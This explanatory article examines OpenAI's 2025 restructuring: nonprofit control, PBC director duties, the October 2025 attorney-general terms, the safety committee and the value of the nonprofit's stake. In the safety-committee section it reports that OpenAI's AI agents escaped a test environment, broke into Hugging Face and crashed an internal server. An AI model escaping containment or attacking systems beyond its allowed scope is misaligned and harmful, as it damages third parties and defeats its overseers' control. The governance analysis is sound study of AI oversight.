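# Brian Mittendorf on OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

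## What OpenAI decided in May 2025

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015, and in early 2025 that charity still controlled the business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control. On 5 May 2025 it dropped that part of the proposal, but it still intended to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The revised plan raises the questions of whether it protected the charity's mission and whether it protected the charity's financial interests in a company that valued itself at $300 billion. The mission is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that work largely on their own and do most jobs of economic value better than people can.

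Brian Mittendorf is an accountant who specialises in nonprofits and holds the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting at The Ohio State University. The Fisher College of Business profile *Brian Mittendorf* credits him with more than 60 articles in peer-reviewed journals and four appearances on the Nonprofit Times list of the 50 most influential people in the sector. He teaches students to read the financial statements of nonprofits and governments, and also comments on charities for a general audience. During the 2016 presidential election, Newswise, a service that connects journalists with academics, offered him as an expert on the Clinton and Trump charities, which he had covered on the blog Counting on Charity. More recent articles on The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Brian Mittendorf* page deal with donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants after taking the tax deduction.

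### A charity with a company inside it

An American charity has no shareholders. Its directors hold its money and property for a stated purpose, and tax law requires donations to stay within the charitable sector, as the Associated Press reporter Thalia Beaty (2024) explained in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*. A charity may still own a for-profit company. The charity receives its share of the profits, and its board decides who runs the company. The Mozilla Foundation, for instance, controls the Mozilla Corporation, a for-profit subsidiary that has made deals with Google and Yahoo. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Beaty that the charitable purpose must come first when the interests of the two sides conflict.

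OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI, Inc., with no products or revenue. Its founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. According to OpenAI (2024), the laboratory raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

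Computing costs ended that arrangement. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, far more than it expected from donors. It therefore created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, and moved most of its staff there. Investors could buy into the company, but OpenAI limited their returns to a set multiple of their investment, a structure it called "capped profit." OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit would receive anything the company made beyond what it owed to all its investors and employees.

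A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale. OpenAI said it was planning for such success, which it expected would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

The nonprofit also held a capped equity stake in the company. It received this stake in 2019 in return for transferring some of its assets to the new company, and the stake matched an independent valuation of those assets, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to the attorney general of California. The lawyers described the stake and the right to profits above the caps as the principal part of the nonprofit's charitable assets. Charitable assets include everything of value that a charity holds for its purpose, so they also include control of the company, although control is much harder to price than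 shares. Experts who spoke to Beaty in October 2024 were already asking what the nonprofit should receive if it gave up control.

OpenAI's 2019 terms put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any decision about payouts. When Altman described the arrangement to Congress in May 2023, he also said that AGI itself was reserved "for the Nonprofit to govern".

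### The plan of December 2024 and the plan of May 2025

By late 2024 investors wanted these terms removed. Reuters, in a report carried by The News International, said OpenAI's latest funding round of $6.6 billion depended on the company changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. The Omaha Daily Record noted that OpenAI would have to return the money if it failed to convert. OpenAI said investors were willing to back it but, at the scale of capital it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

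OpenAI's proposal of 27 December 2024 would have turned the company into a Delaware PBC, a legal form that the state created in 2013. Each PBC names its own public benefit when it incorporates, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Amalgamated Bank and the education platform Coursera are PBCs, as are OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI chose its existing mission as its public benefit, but a duty to balance the mission against other interests is weaker than the 2019 rule that the mission came first.

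Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, then hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, objected in ProMarket that the plan could produce one of the country's best-funded grant-making foundations and still abandon the nonprofit's main purpose, which had been to control how OpenAI developed AI.

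| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The PBC itself; the nonprofit gives up control | The nonprofit |
| Legal form | Delaware PBC | Delaware PBC |
| The nonprofit's stake | Shares at a valuation by independent advisers; size not stated | Shares in an amount that independent advisers support; size not stated |
| Profit caps | Ordinary stock; caps not mentioned, but investors had asked for their removal | Ordinary stock in place of the capped-profit structure |

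OpenAI reversed itself only on control. It still meant to form a PBC and pay the nonprofit in shares, and it was more explicit about the caps than it had been in December. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

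This gave investors most of what they had publicly asked for. They had complained about unfamiliar profit shares, and a company can issue ordinary stock while a charity controls it. Critics had already made this point in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter published in April by academics, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees. The letter argued that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler capital structure required an end to nonprofit control. The only reason it found was OpenAI's remark that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The letter replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose.

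Some of the same critics thought the May concession was worth little. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had signed the April letter, pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that the announcement did not change the plan to convert the business to a PBC. He argued that conversion alone would weaken the nonprofit's control over the business. Whether Whitmer was right depends on the legal powers the nonprofit would have over the PBC.

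### The announcement

Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, introduced the decision on OpenAI's website on 5 May, and Altman's letter followed. Both said the board had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman gave three aims for the new structure: to raise the hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, that OpenAI needed to make its services widely available; to make the nonprofit "the largest and most effective nonprofit in history"; and to deliver beneficial AGI. He called the change a simplification rather than a sale, and wrote that the nonprofit's resources would grow as the PBC grew.

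Taylor and Altman also took questions from reporters that day, adding some details that the post had left out. Taylor declined to say how large a stake the nonprofit would hold, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Taylor said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the people already on the nonprofit's board. The same people would then have duties to both a charity and a company with shareholders.

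Altman conceded that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a fully normal company. But he said the new structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise", and that he was happy to do without investors who did not care about the mission. He also expected that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

The Japanese technology group SoftBank could cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025, as ProMarket noted, citing the New York Times. Altman told reporters that SoftBank remained committed to the full sum under the revised plan. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had not yet approved the plan. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers described the pressure to restructure more bluntly than Altman had, saying that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the existing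 structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure depended on near-term changes to it.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who fail in their duties, and its beneficiaries are the public at large, so American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to enforce those duties. Kathy Jennings had authority over OpenAI as attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta had authority as attorney general of California, where it had its headquarters and held its assets. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval to carry out the December plan.

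They could enforce a fiduciary duty, which is a director's legal duty to act for a particular person, group or purpose. The nonprofit's directors owed theirs to the charitable purpose. The signatories of the April letter cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They warned that the December plan would remove this protection from the development of AGI. Once a PBC outside the nonprofit's control ran the business, its shareholders could sue over the balance its directors struck, but neither the public nor an attorney general acting for it could.

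A charity that wants to change its overall purpose must also ask a court to authorise the change for assets already devoted to the old purpose, and the attorney general is a necessary party to the case, as Chan Loui explained in ProMarket. But the attorney general does not run the charity. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that regulators look mostly at how a board reached its decision, and often defer to its judgment as long as no director stands to gain financially. Tax exemption is a separate, federal matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

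Outside groups had been asking the two attorneys general to intervene for more than a year. The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta in January 2024, two months after the nonprofit's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, and urged him to investigate whether the state should seek to dissolve the nonprofit. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, value the charitable assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. The open letter of the same month went to both attorneys general. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and ten former OpenAI employees. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition concerned with OpenAI's founding mission, met Bonta in May, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

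The April signatories had asked OpenAI to keep nonprofit control, keep the profit caps, ensure that AGI would belong to the nonprofit or a similar body, and honor its Charter promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control but not the caps. Its announcement didn't mention AGI ownership or the Charter promise.

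OpenAI's lawyers answered the 9 April petition on 15 May. They told Bonta that the petitioners were asking the state to block a restructuring that OpenAI was no longer considering, and to value the nonprofit's assets for a change of control that would not happen. They also acknowledged that details of the new structure "remain to be determined". Bonta had not approved the new structure. On the day of the announcement, his office had said only that it was reviewing the plan and that the case "remains an ongoing matter". Jennings's office had not immediately responded to the Associated Press.

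## What Mittendorf has said and written that bears on the plan

A search found no reaction from Mittendorf to the May 2025 plan. The only dated comment by him on OpenAI that it found is a March 2026 email to the Associated Press. By then OpenAI had finished restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and held a stake that OpenAI had valued at $130 billion. On 24 March the foundation pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) includes Mittendorf's remarks.

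Mittendorf cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to what OpenAI does and how far its work serves the charitable mission. He wrote that people "tend to focus on the financial part", meaning whether OpenAI is using the "immense value creation" for a charitable objective. He thought it equally important to ask "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned".

Beaty did not quote Mittendorf answering either question. In the quoted remarks, Mittendorf gives two standards for judging OpenAI, but he does not assess the May plan or mention the PBC, the profit caps or who should control the company.

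### What the tax forms miss

In the yearly return that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service, the OpenAI Foundation reported that its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million during 2024. It received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants. The foundation controlled the maker of ChatGPT, and less than a year later OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at more than 9,000 times its net assets at the end of 2024. From the figures in the return alone, a reader would take it for a small grant-maker running down its savings.

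Older returns can be misleading in a similar way. The nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019, which Beaty described as a significant reduction in its activities. But OpenAI moved most of its staff into the new for-profit company in 2019, and much of the work probably continued there under the nonprofit's control.

These examples are not Mittendorf's, but they support his caution. They also show that it covers two problems, only one of which better accounting could fix. It could put a realistic value on the stake and show what the company spends, but even perfect accounts would not show whether ChatGPT was good for the people who used it.

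### Money and mission as separate tests

Mittendorf's financial question is about how OpenAI uses its wealth, so the size of the nonprofit's stake cannot answer it. In December 2026 the New York Times put the nonprofit's assets at $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants are better evidence of what it does with the money, and they have grown quickly. The $1 billion pledge is about 130 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2024, but less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. In October 2025 the nonprofit had promised $25 billion for similar causes, without saying when it would spend the money.

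Larger grants would not answer the question about the product. Beaty noted that lawsuits accused AI chatbots of worsening mental health crises, that communities feared data centres would raise their electricity bills, and that companies and advocates doubted whether new AI was fit for use in war. The nonprofit said some of its new money would go towards reducing AI's effects on jobs and on mental health, especially children's. Such grants count in OpenAI's favour on the financial question. But if its own products contributed to these harms, that would still count against it on the product question.

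Both questions apply to the May plan, although Mittendorf is not known to have made that connection. OpenAI argued that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit "better resources to support many benefits". That is a promise about money, and its value depends on how many shares the nonprofit receives and what it does with them. Keeping control matters more to the second question, because a board that controls the company can change or withhold a product. But a nonprofit could keep all its legal powers and still fail Mittendorf's test if it let the company sell products that did more harm than good.

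Others had raised the concern about the product when OpenAI announced the plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser who had led a petition against the for-profit conversion, was pleased that the nonprofit would keep control but worried about the details. Hedley said the mission was about "ensuring this technology benefits the public and not shareholders", and that OpenAI's founders had expected those interests might diverge (Associated Press, *OpenAI reverses course, says its nonprofit will continue to control its business*, 2025).

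### Research on companies with two purposes

*Beyond Profits*, a 2019 article in The Accounting Review by Mittendorf, Anil Arya and Ram Ramanan, is the title in his academic work that comes closest to the plan. It is about the rise of organisations with a dual purpose and the consequences for disclosure, the information an organisation gives to outsiders. It predates the May 2025 plan and is not about OpenAI.

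The subject is still relevant because a PBC has two purposes by law. Shareholders who care only about profit can learn much of what they need from a company's accounts. People who also want to know whether a PBC is serving its stated public benefit need other information, such as which profitable products it decided not to release. Low profits might mean that OpenAI had made sacrifices for its mission, or that its costs were high. Applying this to OpenAI is an inference from the article's subject, not a finding by Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan.

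Mittendorf has also pressed for more disclosure by charities. In the title of a 2018 article for Philanthropy Daily, he called for the sponsors of donor-advised funds to "unleash their data". He wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy about proposed accounting rules that, according to the article's summary, would make charities' finances easier to understand at little cost to the charities. In another article there, he found "ominous signs" behind an apparent financial recovery at the National Rifle Association.

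None of this work estimates the monetary value of controlling a company or shows what stake Mittendorf thought would be fair for OpenAI's nonprofit.

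## Whether nonprofit control protected the mission

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would control the PBC, but "control" can mean several things. A parent organisation may choose a company's directors, veto some of their decisions, or make the decisions itself. How effective its control is also depends on what duty the directors owe and who can sue them for breaching it. The 2019 structure is the best comparison for the May 2025 plan because it gave the nonprofit the most direct form of control.

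### Control under the 2019 agreement

The nonprofit managed the old company through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned entity with the power to "control and govern" the business. The nonprofit's directors could therefore give orders without needing a veto or a shareholder vote.

The company's operating agreement required that the mission come first. OpenAI had not published the whole agreement by May 2025, but the same rule appears on the front page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, an OpenAI affiliate, along with a warning to members that the company might never make a profit. The nonprofit's directors ran the business and answered to the attorneys general, so an attorney general could challenge how they ran it.

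These powers were harder to use than they looked. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode showed that staff and investors could defeat a board that had the legal authority to remove him. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous product.

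### The objection to the May plan

A week after the May announcement, five critics wrote to the attorneys general again under the name Not For Private Gain (2025). They included Hedley, Whitmer and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs. OpenAI had given few details, so the critics assumed it would form an ordinary Delaware PBC and worked out what the law's default rules would mean for the mission.

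The critics first argued that the public benefit corporation's directors would have a duty to balance the mission with two other interests, rather than put it first. Every director would owe this same duty, including those the nonprofit appointed. Only shareholders with a significant stake could enforce it, and the critics said that none had done so in any reported case since Delaware created this type of corporation.

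The critics argued that voting control would not make up for the weaker duty. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions such as mergers, but they do not run the company. The critics cited *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court observed in 2005 that a majority of the votes does not by itself give a shareholder active control. The nonprofit could not order the PBC's directors to follow its own duty. It might dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty and "might be required to make the same choice".

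The attorneys general would lose power along with the nonprofit, because they can insist only that its directors use whatever powers they have.

The point about replacement directors seems overstated. The duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight each one gets, so a director whom the nonprofit chose for caution could hold back a lucrative product and still have considered the investors. The nonprofit could probably get the decision it wanted by choosing directors well. The rest of the objection still holds, because the law would allow those directors to put the mission first but wouldn't require it. As a large shareholder, the nonprofit might sue them, but only for failing to balance the interests.

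As a remedy, the critics asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it, making the mission and the Charter the directors' primary duty. Delaware law lets a company add rules about its directors' powers to that document. The critics also wanted the nonprofit to have at least the powers it held under the old agreement, above all the power to dismiss directors and executives. Failing that, they asked for another independent body to enforce the duty.

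### OpenAI's answer

Three days later, on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a letter that answered the April petition, not the new objections. The critics had cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, but the lawyers wrote that it could, "at any time, for any reason". The nonprofit would also have the sole power to appoint directors, and its consent would be necessary for significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company.

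This was more than the default rules would have given the nonprofit. Investors could not install their own board, and the PBC could not quietly drop its mission. But OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the critics' fear that the conversion would weaken the directors' duty to the mission. In their letter, they described the existing company as one with "profit always subordinated to the social mission", but wrote that PBC directors "must balance three interests". They presented this balancing as an advantage that would make the company accountable to investors while the nonprofit's board kept it faithful to the mission.

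### What the October 2025 terms added

The two attorneys general negotiated for another five months before agreeing not to object. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit sets out most of what they obtained.

The nonprofit's Class N common stock gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Its financial stake is in separate, ordinary stock, so it could sell that entire stake and still choose the board, as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

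Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), although those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be hard to win against the nonprofit's wishes while it holds around a quarter of the stock. If each share carries one vote, the holders of roughly nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to vote against the director.

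The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action. It may not, without that approval:

- change its governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
- alter its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Launching a product is not on the list.

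The biggest addition was a rule that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The May critics had asked for this rule to cover the whole business. On all other issues, the directors still balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders'. Those issues include lobbying, which the critics had singled out as a place where profit and mission could conflict.

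The terms also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee stays with the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety. It can halt a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot sit on the board.

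The attorneys general gained commitments they can enforce in addition to the general duties of a charity's directors. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any material weakening of the Class N shares. The memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general block such a change, so stopping one would probably require going to court.

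| | 2019 agreement | May 2025 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit's board manages the company through an entity it owns | The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors and can remove them at will | The nonprofit alone appoints; it can remove directors, and so can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits |
| Vetoes | None needed, since the nonprofit decides | Significant decisions, including a sale or a change of mission | Six listed actions, plus approval of actions on safety and security |
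| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance mission, shareholders and people affected | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise balance |
| Enforcement | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's directors | Attorneys general over the nonprofit's use of its powers; large shareholders over the PBC's balance | As in May, plus court action on the agreed terms |

### A profitable product that might be unsafe

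Under the 2019 agreement, the nonprofit's directors could overrule OpenAI's managers and forbid the release of a lucrative model if they believed criminals could use it to break into hospital networks. Investors would have had little ground for complaint, because they had signed papers that put the mission ahead of their returns. If the directors allowed the release for the sake of revenue, an attorney general could challenge them for betraying the charity's purpose.

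Under the May plan, the nonprofit would have had a slower way to stop the release. OpenAI's lawyers did not list product releases among the decisions that needed the nonprofit's consent, so it would have had to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them. New directors could have stopped the release after weighing the lost income. But Taylor had said that the nonprofit's own directors would probably fill the PBC's board at first, so they would have had to replace themselves. The outcome would have depended on whether they felt their duty to the nonprofit or to the PBC more strongly when they voted.

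The October terms restored a direct way to stop the model, because the Safety and Security Committee could halt it. If the question came to the PBC's directors, they would have to ignore the lost revenue. If the committee let the model through for commercial reasons, an attorney general could act against its members as directors of a charity. For this product, the October terms are much closer to the 2019 agreement than to the May plan.

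The nonprofit's power depends on the kind of harm. A chatbot that no criminal can misuse might still make lonely people more isolated. The committee's power would then depend on whether this is a "safety and security" issue, a phrase that Aguilar and Bracy say the PBC's founding documents leave undefined. If it is not, the nonprofit could only persuade or replace directors. Mittendorf's question, whether the product is serving humanity, applies to both isolation and criminal misuse.

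The committee must also learn about a problem in time to act. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for models with dangerous capabilities, ordinarily leaves the release decision to Altman or a designee. An internal group assesses the risks and advises, and the committee can overrule the decision once it is made.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

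All of this depends on the nonprofit's directors being willing to act against the PBC, and most of them are also directors of the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to keep mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This makes some sense, since a separate nonprofit board might know too little about the business to oversee it well, and two hostile boards could paralyse a company. But the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors means little when most of the people who hold that power are those same directors.

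In October 2025, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Hedley saw "silver linings" in the mission-only duty and the committee's power over releases, but thought the near-identical boards significantly undermined the power to hire and fire. The attorneys general had partly anticipated this problem. They required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer delivers with outside counsel. They also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board.

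OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Christiano said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that this made the committee's work more important and challenging than ever.

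The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, called the appointment the bare minimum. The criticism has some merit, because more directors now have divided duties. Before July 2026, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI then added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards and Christiano to the nonprofit's alone, so nine of the eleven directors now serve on both. Christiano and Kolter cannot outvote the others on whom to appoint to the PBC or whether to keep the Class N shares. They are likely to have the most influence on the committee, where Christiano's technical knowledge matters most.

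Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the banks that Vélez and Vince lead are OpenAI customers. Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. The October terms require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board judges who qualifies.

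### The safety committee in practice

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or when, so some of the delays may predate the October terms.

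A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the damage, which occurred while OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded safeguards if it had known of the danger. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

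The same critics found no public sign, as of early September, that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had no chief executive either. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer may be a fair account of who does the daily work, but it leaves out the nonprofit's job of checking that work, which a few part-time directors can hardly do alone.

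In November 2026 California sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. The state can therefore sue the PBC directly when its conduct harms the public, an option the May 2025 critics had largely left out. But such a suit comes after the harm that nonprofit control was meant to prevent.

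Jennings has defended the settlement, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she also said that she and Bonta would continue to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though a "significant downgrade" from the control the nonprofit had before. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits at UCLA, also told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals. But she had doubts about the directors who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the law makes it disclose so little. The contract that defines the committee's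 right of approval, for example, is still secret.

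## Whether the charity's financial interests were protected

Under the May 2025 plan, the nonprofit would keep control of the company but exchange its capped stake and its potentially far larger right to profits above the caps for ordinary shares.

OpenAI's May 2025 announcement said the nonprofit would be "a large shareholder" but did not say how many shares it would receive. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote of "a substantial equity stake". Chan Loui told ProMarket (2025) that it sounded like a large stake but not a majority. In September OpenAI first gave a figure for the stake, above $100 billion. When the restructuring closed in October, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

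### Profits above a cap compared with a share of all profits

A simplified example with one outside investor shows what the nonprofit exchanged. The investor puts in $10 million under the first round's 100-fold cap, so its returns stop at $1 billion (TechCrunch used the same example in 2019). Every dollar after that goes to the nonprofit. Under the alternative arrangement, the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares and the investor owns the rest.

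| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.13 billion |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $0.26 billion |
| $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $0.78 billion |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

If the company pays out D billion dollars, the nonprofit gets D − 1 billion under the old cap (once D is above 1) and 0.26 × D billion with the shares. The two are equal when 0.74 × D = 1, so D is about 1.35. The nonprofit gets more with the shares until payouts reach that point, after which it would have got more under the cap, by an amount that grows with D.

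Which claim is worth more in advance therefore depends on how likely a large payout is. If the only possible payouts were $0.5 billion and $3 billion, the old right would be worth more on average as long as the larger payout had at least a one-in-ten chance. The exchange was expensive for the nonprofit if we accept OpenAI's 2019 forecast of enormous success. Altman later expected many strong AGI companies, which makes a large payout less likely and the exchange easier to defend.

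OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits. A lower multiple helps the nonprofit, but later investors also put in much more money. An investor who contributed $10 billion under a fivefold cap could collect $50 billion before reaching it. The nonprofit's position depended on the total of all the capped claims ahead of its own, which OpenAI had not published. The nonprofit also held a capped stake, which could have paid something before other investors reached their caps.

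It also leaves out dilution. If new shares make up a tenth of the enlarged total, a 26% holding falls to 23.4%. The nonprofit loses money only if the company sells those shares too cheaply. Otherwise, the new cash makes up for the smaller percentage. New investors were a cost under the old arrangement too, because each added a capped claim ahead of the nonprofit's.

Finally, the example leaves out the value of control. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors, so it did not need to receive as much as a charity selling the whole business. But it gave up some of its authority over how those directors run the company, and nobody has published an estimate of what that authority was worth.

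### Judging the price in May 2025

When OpenAI announced the plan, nobody outside the company could have done this calculation for the real company, because the number of shares and the total of the caps were not available. The $300 billion valuation was little help. As the financial columnist Matt Levine (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, different investors had rights to different parts of the company's future profits. The price of one investor's claim therefore did not reveal the value of the nonprofit's. Recent investors had also made their money conditional on a change of structure, so the price they paid probably reflected some hope that the caps would be removed. To that extent, it included value that still belonged to the nonprofit.

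OpenAI later said that the nonprofit's board had taken advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But when OpenAI described the deal, it gave the value of the new shares and left out the advisers' estimate of what the old profit right was worth. An outsider would need both figures to judge whether the exchange was fair.

### Musk's bid

Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025 was the only outside offer available for comparison. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April cited it when they argued for a proper valuation of the charitable assets.

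OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's bid a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising. They cited news reports that his lawyers had offered to withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. A bidder with a rival company might pay too much to hurt OpenAI, or name a price without expecting to pay it, so the amount of the bid is weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer would have offered.

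The bid also differed from the exchange because Musk wanted control, which the nonprofit was going to keep. At the $300 billion valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion, almost $20 billion less than the bid. That gap doesn't prove the nonprofit was underpaid, because it kept the power to appoint the directors. By October, OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion, and the same percentage was worth more than Musk had offered. That doesn't prove the exchange was fair either, since the old profit right would probably have gained value too.

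The lawyers also argued that the bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit would keep control. They had a point, but the nonprofit was still exchanging its right to profits for shares, so it needed a sound valuation of that right whoever controlled the company.

### The tax filings

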